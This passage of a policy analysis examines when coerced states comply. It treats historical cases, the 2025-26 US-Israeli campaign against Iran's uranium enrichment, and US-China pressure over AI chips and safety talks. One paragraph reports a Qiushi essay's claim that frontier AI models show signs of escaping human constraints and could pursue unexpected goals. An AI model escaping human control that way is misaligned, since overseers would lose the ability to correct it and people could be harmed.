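| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 1939 | Accept Soviet military bases | Not for long | Their independence, until mid-1940 |
| Japan, August 1945 | Surrender | Yes, at enormous cost | The emperor and much of the civil government, under occupation |
| China, August 1969 | Return to border talks | Yes | Its territory, weapons and government |
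| Serbia, June 1999 | Withdraw from Kosovo | Yes | The rest of Serbia, and its president for another 16 months |

Czechoslovakia in 1938 counts against both explanations. It had a large army, strong fortifications and every reason to expect further demands. But its ally France would not fight, and Britain and France pressed it to cede the Sudetenland to Germany. A state's ability to resist depends on its allies as well as its army. The Czechoslovak government accepted the deal despite a clear commitment problem. The fortifications were in the territory it gave up, so when Hitler demanded the rest of the country less than six months later, President Emil Hácha had little left to fight with.

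Poland refused Germany's demands later in 1939. Haun doesn't count those demands as a threat to Poland's survival, so his rule wrongly predicts that Poland would give in. An explanation based on fear of further demands correctly predicts the refusal, because Poland had just seen what happened to its neighbor.

Haun argues that the Baltic states complied with Soviet demands because they could not resist. They did have small armies, so he must mean that they had no real hope of success. The Soviet Union took over all three in 1940 despite their compliance, though fighting might not have helped them either. Finland refused demands that Haun considers milder. In the war that followed, it lost more territory than Stalin had asked for, but it stayed independent.

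Serbia is the clearest exception to Haun's rule. It regarded Kosovo as part of its homeland and could still fight after 78 days of NATO bombing. By Haun's account, its president, Slobodan Milosevic, conceded once the expected economic damage outweighed the political value of keeping the province. Sustained punishment can sometimes make a state give up homeland territory when the loss doesn't threaten its survival.

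### Japan in 1945

The Allies demanded that Japan surrender unconditionally, which is close to the most extreme demand one state can make of another. Japan gave in on August 14, 1945, eight days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Downes and Glaser classify this as a surprise case.

The number of deaths alone can't explain Japan's surrender. *Tempting Fate*, Avey's study of conflicts between nuclear and non-nuclear states, puts the immediate deaths at Hiroshima at 70,000 to 130,000. The firebombing of Tokyo in March had killed an estimated 84,000 to 100,000 people, and Japan had fought on. The atomic bomb was different because a single aircraft could now cause destruction that had previously taken a huge fleet.

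But Japan was already close to total defeat. It had lost most of its navy, and American bombers had burned many of its cities. The Soviet Union declared war on August 8, which ended Japanese hopes that Moscow would help negotiate a peace. The United States dropped the second atomic bomb on Nagasaki the next day. These events came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed to Japan's surrender.

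Japan still had a large army at home and could have inflicted heavy losses on an invading force, so its leaders had some choice. On August 10 they offered to accept the Allied terms if the emperor kept his powers. The United States replied that he would be subject to the Allied commander and that the Japanese people would eventually choose their own form of government. The reply did not promise that the throne would survive, but it left that possible, and the throne did survive. The terms therefore seem to have mattered even after near-total defeat and two atomic bombs.

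### China and the Soviet Union in 1969

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their disputed border in March 1969. The Soviet Union wanted China to return to border negotiations and hinted that it might use nuclear weapons. China held out in June but agreed to talk after more alarming threats in August and September. China had tested its first nuclear weapon only five years earlier, and its arsenal was far smaller than the Soviet one.

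China's leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October. But they only had to send negotiators, who could then refuse to concede anything important. The case suggests that a great power can frighten another into talks. It doesn't show what China would have done if the Soviet Union had demanded that it dismantle its nuclear program, which would be closer to demanding that a state give up its AI program.

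### Why non-nuclear states defy nuclear ones

By Avey's count, states without nuclear weapons fought 16 wars against nuclear-armed states between 1945 and 2010, and 19 against each other. In many of the disputes Avey studied, the non-nuclear state resisted even though it could have given way without losing its territory or its government. Haun's rule can't explain those refusals, because survival was not at stake.

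Avey argues that using nuclear weapons has drawbacks even when the enemy can't retaliate with its own. A strike might destroy the thing in dispute, harm friendly countries, bring other states into the war or encourage more of them to build nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state will accept these risks only if it is in serious danger, so its opponent can estimate how far to go without provoking a nuclear strike. In 1973, for example, Egypt attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai, which Israel had captured six years earlier, but did not try to conquer Israel.

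The argument implies that a non-nuclear state with strong conventional forces has to be more careful than a weak one, because it poses a greater danger to its opponent and so gives it more reason to use nuclear weapons. Avey therefore expects that in most of these wars the non-nuclear state will also have much weaker conventional forces than its opponent.

The states in Avey's case studies were highly resolved. Their opponents' nuclear weapons limited how they fought but did not make them give in. A rival under pressure over AI could likewise continue its program while avoiding anything that might provoke an attack. However, Avey looks only at disputes that had already begun, so the study doesn't show how many states avoided a dispute because they feared an opponent's nuclear weapons.

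### The danger of a circular argument

Haun judges whether a demand threatened the target's survival by what it would take away. He asks whether complying would seriously threaten the target's control of its government, its people or its homeland, or the viability of its economy. He does this to avoid inferring the threat from the outcome. If every refusal showed that survival was at stake and every concession showed that it wasn't, the explanation would fit every case and predict nothing. His rule is wrong in 26 of 77 cases, so it isn't true by definition.

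Haun has no equally firm test of whether a target could resist, although his results depend heavily on that judgment. He counts Austria as unable to resist Germany in 1938 but Albania, whose army was much smaller, as able to resist Italy in 1939. He may have classified them differently because Albania briefly fought back. If so, he has used Albania's refusal to give in as evidence that it could resist.

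The safest evidence comes from before the target's decision. It could include what leaders said in private, whether anyone had recently tried to overthrow them, and whether their forces had a workable plan for resisting. Saddam's remark to Primakov in October 1990 is useful because he made it three months before the war, although he may have been bargaining for better terms.

Public statements are less reliable because a government under threat has a reason to call its program vital, whether or not its leaders believe it. This applies to Iran's uranium enrichment as well as to AI. The sacrifices a government made for its program before the threat would be better evidence of how much it values the program, though even large ones would not prove that its leaders expected to lose power without it.

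## The attempt to force Iran to give up enrichment, 2025-2026

The United States and Israel have gone to war with Iran twice since June 2025, partly to end its uranium enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power plants run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while nuclear weapons use about 90 percent, so a state that makes its own fuel is part of the way to a bomb. The attacks stopped all known enrichment in Iran, but by early December 2026 Iran had not agreed to give it up.

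### From the 2015 deal to the second war

Iran had accepted limits on enrichment before, in a 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years and to allow intrusive inspections in return for eased sanctions. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although Iran was complying, and restored American sanctions. Iran later went far beyond the limits, and by June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to Davenport's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (2026). With further enrichment, that could be enough for up to ten bombs.

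In June 2025, while American and Iranian envoys were still negotiating, Israel attacked Iran and the United States joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged every known Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan that inspectors had never visited, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The two governments were talking again by February 2026. On February 26, Iran offered to stop enriching for several years and then resume on a limited scale. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, reported "substantial progress". The two sides agreed to hold technical talks on March 2, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28.

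The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. The attackers said they wanted regime change as well as an end to the nuclear and missile threat, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas exports. The United States blockaded Iranian ports. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire that began on April 8.

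On June 17 (June 18 in some accounts), Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that declared the war over and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final deal. The truce lasted about two weeks. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and struck back. In July, after Iran attacked three tankers, Trump declared the ceasefire "over". The August 17 deadline passed without a deal, and the United States turned to a new economic campaign.

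In late September, Iran offered to reopen the strait if the United States lifted its blockade, released frozen Iranian funds and waived oil sanctions, with all fighting to end within seven days. A senior Iranian official told Hafezi and Durfee (2026) that Iran would make no nuclear concessions even if the United States accepted (*Iran will make no nuclear concessions, Iranian official says*). In November, Iran's security chief repeated that the country's enriched uranium would not leave Iran, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Days later, a foreign ministry spokesman ruled out suspending or reducing enrichment, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026).

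On December 5, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks could resume on the basis of the June memorandum if Washington was serious. The same day, an Iranian naval commander said the strait was still closed and vowed to break the American blockade, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

### How the demands changed

Asharq Al-Awsat's *What Do 'Expert Level' Talks Signal* describes the deal under discussion before the first war as limits on Iran's nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. By February 2026 the United States was demanding far more, but it retreated from some of those demands during the second war.

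| When | What the United States wanted | What Iran offered or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Limits on the program | Discussed limits in exchange for sanctions relief |
| February 2026 | No enrichment, dismantled facilities, and all enriched uranium gas out of the country | A pause of several years, then enrichment up to 20 percent; dilution of its 60 percent uranium |
| May 2026 | A 20-year suspension of enrichment | A 5-year suspension |
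| June 2026 | A 15-year suspension; dilution of the stockpile, preferably followed by shipment abroad | A shorter suspension; dilution, with the uranium staying in Iran |
| September to November 2026 | Return of inspectors and a settlement over the stockpile | No suspension, no reduction and no shipment abroad |

The figures for May come from Tocci's *From Epic Fury to Epic Failure in Iran* (2026), which describes them as reported rather than confirmed. Later that month, an American official said that a draft agreement contained no suspension and left the issue to later talks, according to The Express Tribune's *US official says Washington, Tehran reach preliminary deal*.

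American officials also wanted limits on Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad, and at times they wanted a new government there. The memorandum contained none of this, and the United States promised in it not to interfere in Iran's internal affairs.

Iran's position hardened. In May and June the two sides were mainly arguing about how many years a suspension should last, but by November Iran was publicly refusing any suspension. The refusal may be partly a bargaining position, since a government that expects to trade something away has little reason to concede it in advance.

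### What force destroyed and what Iran agreed to

Force could destroy facilities and weapons without Iran's consent. It wrecked the enrichment plants and the facility that turned uranium into the gas that centrifuges need. In March 2026, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. The second war also destroyed much of Iran's air force and navy.

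Finding out what was left after the bombing required Iran's cooperation. Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, return to the bombed sites. The inspectors are supposed to check Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent every month, but they have been unable to verify the stockpile since June 2025. They also don't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In November, Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the United States was threatening to attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The bombing therefore left outsiders less able to confirm that enrichment had stopped.

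Iran conceded much less in the memorandum than it had lost to military force. The text, published in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), repeated Iran's old pledge not to develop nuclear weapons. Iran accepted that its stockpile would, at a minimum, be diluted inside the country under IAEA supervision, but the two sides had yet to agree on a method or schedule. It also promised to keep its program as it was during the talks. Since no enrichment was known to be under way, this amounted to a promise not to restart it while the talks continued.

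The United States promised to end the blockade within 30 days, allow oil sales immediately and release frozen funds. A final deal would end all sanctions and include a plan to raise at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction.

### Why Iran has refused

Davenport points out that Iran's negotiators had long rejected any deal that required zero enrichment. The refusal therefore did not originate with the 2018 withdrawal, the killing of Iran's leaders or the closure of the strait, though each may help explain why Iran has held out since.

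An older reason is that Iran's leaders connect enrichment with independence and security. The Quincy Institute's *Containment, Resistance, and the MOU* traces this to foreign intervention, including the coup of 1953 and the war with Iraq in the 1980s. It says they also saw the ability to enrich as a deterrent and a bargaining tool. In February 2026, the American envoy Steve Witkoff offered free fuel for Iran's research reactors if it stopped enriching, and by his account the Iranians called the offer "an assault on our dignity". Accepting it would also have made Iran depend for fuel on the United States, which had abandoned their last agreement.

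Haun's argument that targets resist threats to their survival fits the call for regime change better than the demand to end enrichment, because Iran could give up its centrifuges and keep its territory and government. Iran's interest in a temporary suspension also suggests that its leaders did not regard every limit on enrichment as fatal. But after the attackers killed the supreme leader and called for a new government, his successors had more reason to fear that any concession would encourage another attempt to remove them.

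They also had reason to doubt American promises. Iran lost the benefits of the 2015 deal despite complying with it, and then came under attack twice during negotiations. Daily Sabah's *Iran's top diplomat sits down with IAEA chief* (2026) reports that the United States ordered a second aircraft carrier group to the region in February. This probably made the American threat more believable but, because of the assurance dilemma, made the promise of restraint less believable. The memorandum banned threats of force, yet Trump publicly threatened to resume bombing if Iran did not comply or the talks failed.

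The terms of the memorandum are some evidence that this distrust was real. Talks on the final deal would begin only after the United States had started to lift the blockade, allow oil sales and release funds, and a binding UN Security Council resolution would endorse the result. The Council had also endorsed the 2015 deal, but the United States left it anyway. Still, a government that was only short of money might have asked for the same early relief. The United States also distrusted Iran, because Iran resumed restricting shipping soon after promising safe passage.

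Small Wars Journal's *Destruction is Not Strategy* (2026) blames unclear demands, arguing that Iran could not know whether nuclear restraint would be enough because the United States and Israel also demanded changes to its missiles, alliances and government. This can't explain the refusal in February, when the American position on enrichment was blunt and Iran answered with a specific counteroffer. It better explains the period since August. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new economic campaign would not end "until this regime stands alone", which gave Iran no indication of how to end it.

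The same article argues that the strikes killed people whom the attackers needed to approve and enforce a deal. Yet Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, authorized the memorandum less than four months after the attack, despite reservations about its terms. Iranian officials have also been fairly consistent in public since then. The change of leaders may matter more for what the new leaders want than for their ability to approve and enforce a deal. Observers think Mojtaba Khamenei is closer to the Revolutionary Guard and more willing to take risks than his father was, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Six months in, Iran's regime stands, U.S. goals remain unmet* (2026).

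Control of the Strait of Hormuz probably improved Iran's bargaining position more than anything else did. In June 2025, Iran had responded to the American strikes with a single missile attack on a base in Qatar. In 2026 it disrupted shipping through the strait, and oil rose from $60–70 a barrel to peaks of nearly $140, according to *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran*. The memorandum then offered Iran more than the United States had been willing to give before the war, in exchange for reopening the strait, which had been open until the war began.

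This leverage may have made a nuclear deal harder in another way. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) finds that Iran kept its old red lines and added control of the strait to them. The two governments now have another dispute to settle, and Iran can offer concessions on the strait, instead of on its nuclear program, in exchange for economic relief.

### The case for force

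Supporters of the strikes can say that force stopped enrichment without an agreement. In FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), the analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu argued in June that Iran was not enriching uranium, unless at a secret plant, and that the United States should not make concessions in negotiations for what it had already won by force. If the aim was to interrupt enrichment, brute force succeeded. However, most of that success seems to have come from the 12-day war in June 2025. By Gabbard's account, the much larger war of 2026 had little enrichment capacity left to destroy.

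Keeping the program shut without Iran's consent could require more strikes whenever Iran tried to rebuild, and the attackers would have to find any new plants without help from inspectors. Strikes also cannot erase what Iranian engineers know. A lasting result therefore still seems to depend on the Iranian government's consent.

Economic pressure could still produce a concession. The Quincy Institute puts the direct damage from the war at $270 billion and estimates that Iran's economy is about half the size it could have been without a decade of sanctions and periodic war. Pezeshkian and the speaker of parliament have warned of the consequences of economic collapse. Serbia gave up Kosovo only after 78 days of bombing, so a long refusal does not prove that a state will never give way.

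But the Iranian government can direct the hardship away from the people it most needs. According to the Quincy Institute, public employees receive on average about three times as much welfare support per person as other Iranians. The blockade does seem to put pressure on Iran's leaders, since they offered in September to reopen the strait to end it. So far, though, they have not been willing to give up enrichment for the same relief.

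The United States is under pressure too. By August, Trump faced poor poll numbers, a sluggish economy and shrinking stocks of key weapons, according to Naharnet's *A deal with Iran over the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Each government may be holding out, hoping that the pressure on the other will become unbearable first.

### What the 2015 deal suggests about offers

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program that inspectors could verify, which two wars have not achieved. This is good evidence that its resistance was not fixed, especially as Ali Khamenei was already supreme leader. It is weaker evidence that offers work better than threats, because the main benefit on offer was relief from sanctions imposed earlier to coerce Iran. The 2015 deal also demanded less, since it let Iran keep enriching, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the offer from the effect of the milder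 demand.

The US withdrawal in 2018 from the 2015 nuclear deal made the next bargain harder. Iran's former foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the deal an exception to Iran's usual strategy of resistance, and said Iran returned to resistance after the withdrawal. The Quincy Institute argues that such failures strengthened the Iranian politicians who believed Washington wanted submission rather than compromise. On December 6, 2026, Araghchi said that Iran did not trust the United States. He wanted Washington to meet seven Iranian demands, or at least take confidence-building steps so that technical talks on them could begin, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

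The truce collapsed over shipping before the negotiators had done much work on the nuclear program. After the first round of talks in June 2026, Iran's spokesman said that the Americans had presented their nuclear positions but that the two sides had not discussed details. Iran never had to choose between its enrichment program and a worked-out version of the large package the Americans offered that month. The episode therefore does not show that generous offers fail once a state has broken its word.

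### How far the case applies to AI

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the United States and Israel could bomb it for weeks without risking nuclear retaliation. A similar attack on China would carry that risk, so a threat to launch one would be much harder to believe. China is also far stronger than Iran in other respects. If overwhelming superiority has not gotten Iran to agree to give up enrichment, a smaller advantage seems unlikely to get China to accept an equally harsh demand.

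That comparison has limits, because few states control anything like the Strait of Hormuz. The United States also combined its nuclear demand with a call for regime change, so the case provides little evidence of how a government would respond if a rival sought a mutual cap on AI training but not regime change.

Giving up frontier AI could also harm a state more than giving up enrichment would harm Iran. Iran's only running power reactor uses Russian uranium, so the country could stop enriching without losing electricity. But if a state gave up its frontier AI, the companies and public services that rely on its models would have to replace them or do without.

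AI would also be harder to destroy or count. Enrichment takes place in large plants at fixed sites, and inspectors can measure the uranium it produces in kilograms. Even so, they could not verify what had happened to Iran's stockpile after the bombing. The largest AI data centers are also fixed targets, but a trained model is a set of files that engineers can copy and store elsewhere. An attack might delay the training of new models but leave the rival with the ones it already had.

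## What US-China pressure over AI has shown so far

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, the only case so far of one leading AI power putting sustained pressure on another. It is an odd example of coercion because American officials have never publicly said what China would have to do about its AI program to get the controls lifted.

### Export controls without a demand

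The first rules required licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The United States can pursue that aim without Beijing deciding anything, so the controls work more like brute force than compellence.

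The newest rule is similar in that it gives China's government no condition to meet. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered overseas data centers that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users. It also added license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, the stated purpose was to stop companies from evading existing restrictions by renting computing power abroad.

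The United States did bargain with some controls in 2025, but it traded them for minerals. In April it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed the decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. In December, President Trump also allowed sales of the more powerful H200.

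The United States has not demanded that China limit its AI program, so this record can't show that China would refuse. It does give some evidence of how much a leading country can slow a rival by withholding chips. In 2026, McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* estimated that China would produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power that year as American firms, but that its AI was only eight months behind. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the narrow gap to loopholes. Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, smuggle others, rent more through the cloud, and copy American models by training on their outputs.

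Chinese writers draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same small gap. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), says the gap with the United States keeps narrowing and points to Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 fourth of 189 models.

### Domestic chips, rare earths and the Busan truce

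China has responded partly by trying to make its own chips. That effort began long before the controls, with a national investment fund in 2014, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips even though those chips were worse than Nvidia's.

By November 2026, China was buying few H200s even though American licenses allowed the sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's attempt to build its own range of chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that expected to lose a decisive race within a year or two would presumably want every good chip it could get, so the few purchases suggest that Beijing puts more weight on long-term independence. But they could also mean that Chinese companies were getting better chips by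 other routes, or that Beijing was holding out for better terms.

China also restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, cars, weapons and chipmaking equipment. It refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of the metals. Some foreign carmakers soon had to pause production.

That autumn the two governments escalated again. On September 29 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms it had already blacklisted. Ten days later, China announced rare-earth rules that also covered some goods made abroad. Under the rules, China would individually review exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

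Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30.

| | Gave up | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The ownership rule, for a year; half of a 20 percent tariff linked to fentanyl; the threatened new tariff | The main controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| China | The October rare-earth rules, for a year; some restrictions on mineral sales | The April licensing system; its AI program |

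Each side mostly dropped measures it had adopted or threatened in the previous few weeks, and neither gave up anything it had long depended on. China got the United States to pause an export restriction, which is more than the United States got from China over AI, but the United States had not asked China for anything on AI.

The truce limited US tariffs on Chinese goods to about 20 percent, after the dispute briefly pushed them above 100 percent. By September 2026 Washington was again pressing Beijing over supplies of rare-earth magnets, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The truce was due to expire that November. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, its future appeared to depend on another meeting in Miami in mid-December.

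Busan partly supports the view that capability has to be specific to the dispute. The American lead in AI models did little to protect carmakers from a shortage of magnets. But tariffs and the threat of wider trade losses also affected both governments, so it is hard to say how much of the American concession was due to rare earths.

### What Beijing is afraid of

China's leaders would resist a limit on AI most strongly if they saw it as a threat to survival. They might fear falling behind the United States, losing control of AI, or losing power at home, and each fear would lead them to resist different demands.

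There is plenty of evidence that Chinese officials worry about falling behind. McGuire says Chinese officials and companies have repeatedly called American export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. But Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a February 2026 essay for the research institute RAND, says most reports on Chinese official views agree that Chinese experts did not see a decisive defeat approaching. They expected a more gradual competition, in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. They also thought models anyone can download could help China win users around the world.

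Mazarr is summarizing other people's reports and did not survey Chinese officials. Experts may also be calmer than the leaders they advise. Still, others have reached similar conclusions. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan observes that Chinese technology executives talk openly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but that policymakers don't seem focused on racing to build it. An undated article in The Wire China also argues that China is not racing toward AGI. This could change quickly, and Mazarr himself says that a single profound advance could make either side fear strategic defeat.

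Chinese officials have also become more open about the danger of losing control of AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people don't expect and might even threaten human survival.

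This is a striking statement for a party journal, but it is one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan also discusses fake recordings of politicians, attacks on power and water systems, and developing countries' small share of AI companies, and blames repeated "unilateral export controls" for declining trust between major powers. The essay calls for firm safety limits and human control, but also for each country's right to choose its own form of regulation. It recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and does not propose a cap on training.

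Evidence that Chinese leaders fear for party rule is more indirect. China's 2023 rules on generative AI ban content that incites the subversion of state power, so the party sees some uses of the technology as a political danger. That gives it a reason to control AI at home but doesn't show much about how leaders would react to a foreign demand. The Chinese military strategists McGuire cites are more relevant. They argue that Soviet concessions in arms control talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Leaders who accept that lesson might see even a limited concession on AI as a step toward losing power. However, military writers don't necessarily speak for the party leadership, and they may have their own reasons to oppose arms control.

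Beijing's response to each demand on the ladder would depend on which of the three fears was strongest. A government afraid of falling behind would reject a one-sided cap but might accept a mutual one. A government afraid of losing control of AI would have a reason to share safety information and perhaps to accept a mutual cap as well. A government worried mainly about its own rule might object most to foreign inspectors or to any public sign of submission. The evidence does not show that Beijing sees every limit on AI as a demand that threatens its survival. There is much less evidence on how it would see a demand for dismantlement, because it has not had to respond to one.

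### The 2026 dialogue

The United States and China held an earlier dialogue on AI safety in 2024. McGuire says the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Later that year the two countries agreed that humans, rather than AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Officials held a first discussion in September during trade negotiations, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* ("Commerce Ministry: China and the US hold first dialogue on AI"; Qin 秦燕玲, 2026). At the White House later that month, the two leaders set up the regular dialogue and incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *Trump and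 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

The channel could help in an emergency, but neither government had to limit its AI program to create it. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. In mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

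Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether officials also held the round of talks due by November. Neither Bessent's comments after the summit nor Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentioned those talks.

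Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. Xinhua reported Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but it mentioned no specific agreement on military uses. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

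McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be the only military area in which the two countries would give up the advantages of using AI. The Shenzhen announcement, as worded, goes further. But a commander can meet the requirement for human involvement by approving a plan that AI drew up, so the announcement does not yet show that McGuire was wrong.

The chip dispute continued. The United States issued its remote-access rule three days before the summit, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two sides left their disagreements over chips and export controls unresolved. Both governments also resisted limits on their freedom of action. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning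 criticized "closed and exclusive" groups after the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* ("Foreign Ministry: both sides in contact about the leaders' meeting") (Zeng 曾玥, 2026).

### Whether pressure has to come first

McGuire argues that China won't accept serious limits while it believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. McGuire therefore wants the United States to hold a narrow dialogue on safety, refuse to discuss export controls in it, and close the loopholes in those controls. McGuire thinks closing them could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. If Chinese leaders then saw the gap growing and considered American AI a profound danger, McGuire expects they would want an agreement that put even modest limits on the United States. They would also comply, because they would expect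 superior American AI to catch any cheating.

The argument is that pressure would make China's alternative to a deal worse, not that China would give in to an explicit threat. The deal would also bind the United States. Both points make the argument more plausible than one for compelling one-sided disarmament.

The main reply is that pressure could also make a deal look worse. Mazarr thinks the competition is fairly stable partly because neither side expects a sudden defeat, and he recommends restraint and reassurance to keep it stable. McGuire wants China to see American AI as a profound risk, which could create the fear Mazarr hopes to avoid. Graylin also warns in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that cutting China off from chips while accelerating American development could lead to results far worse than the threat the strategy is meant to address.

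An example with arbitrary numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that catching up is worth 100 to China's leaders. They will accept a mutual cap if it is worth more to them than continuing to try to catch up, given the risks.

| | Worth of staying behind | Worth of a deal | They accept if their chance of catching up is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra pressure | 40 | 60 | 33% |
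| Pressure makes them distrust the deal | 40 | 45 | 8% |
| Pressure also makes staying behind more dangerous | 20 | 45 | 31% |

In the first row, controls that cut China's chance of catching up from 50 to 25 percent would produce a deal. In the second, the same controls would fail because China's leaders expect the United States to exploit the deal. In the third, the controls would work again because staying behind is so dangerous that China's leaders would prefer even a deal they distrust. McGuire expects something like the first or third row, while those who favor reassurance worry about the second.

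Pressure might also fail to reduce China's chance of catching up. When Chinese companies can't buy chips from Nvidia, they may buy from domestic suppliers, which could improve with the experience. China's chip production is only 2 percent of American production, far too little to replace what it would lose, so tighter controls would probably slow it for some years, but might leave it less dependent on the United States afterward.

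A larger lead could also make the United States less willing to accept limits. Trump already cites American leadership as a reason to avoid new guardrails, and a president with a two-year lead would have more to protect. McGuire is probably right that both countries want to keep biological weapons away from terrorists. That shared interest could more easily support an agreement on a few dangerous capabilities than a general cap on training.

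McGuire's account of verification also needs more support. He says any agreement China accepted under present conditions would be impossible to verify, but that China would fear detection if the American lead were larger. Both claims can be true only if better AI would let the United States find violations it can't find now. Finding a hidden training run might depend more on access to buildings, chips and people than on the quality of American models.

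Evidence from the Cold War is mixed. McGuire points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. But neither agreement limited the size of their arsenals. The two countries made no such deal in the 1960s, when the United States had a large lead, and first agreed to limits in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up in long-range missiles. This counts against the idea that a rival must lose hope of catching up before it will accept limits, although satellites had also made limits easier to verify by 1972.

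### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The order of events in 2024–26 gives the pressure-first argument little support. China used the 2024 dialogue to complain about the controls, and it agreed to an incident channel in 2026, after the United States had loosened its limits on chip sales. But AI also became much more capable in those years, relations between the two presidents improved, and China gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the channel. The same events would also fit a Chinese strategy of using safety talks to get better access to chips.

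The November 2026 rule could provide a better test. If it works as McGuire expects, Chinese developers should fall further behind over the next year or two, and Chinese chipmakers should fail to make up the loss. Beijing should then become more willing to discuss limits it previously rejected. The case for reassurance would be stronger if Chinese chip production instead rises faster than expected, or if Chinese officials start describing American AI as a threat to China's survival and refuse even modest proposals. Researchers would have to allow for other causes, since American companies might pull ahead for reasons unrelated to the controls.

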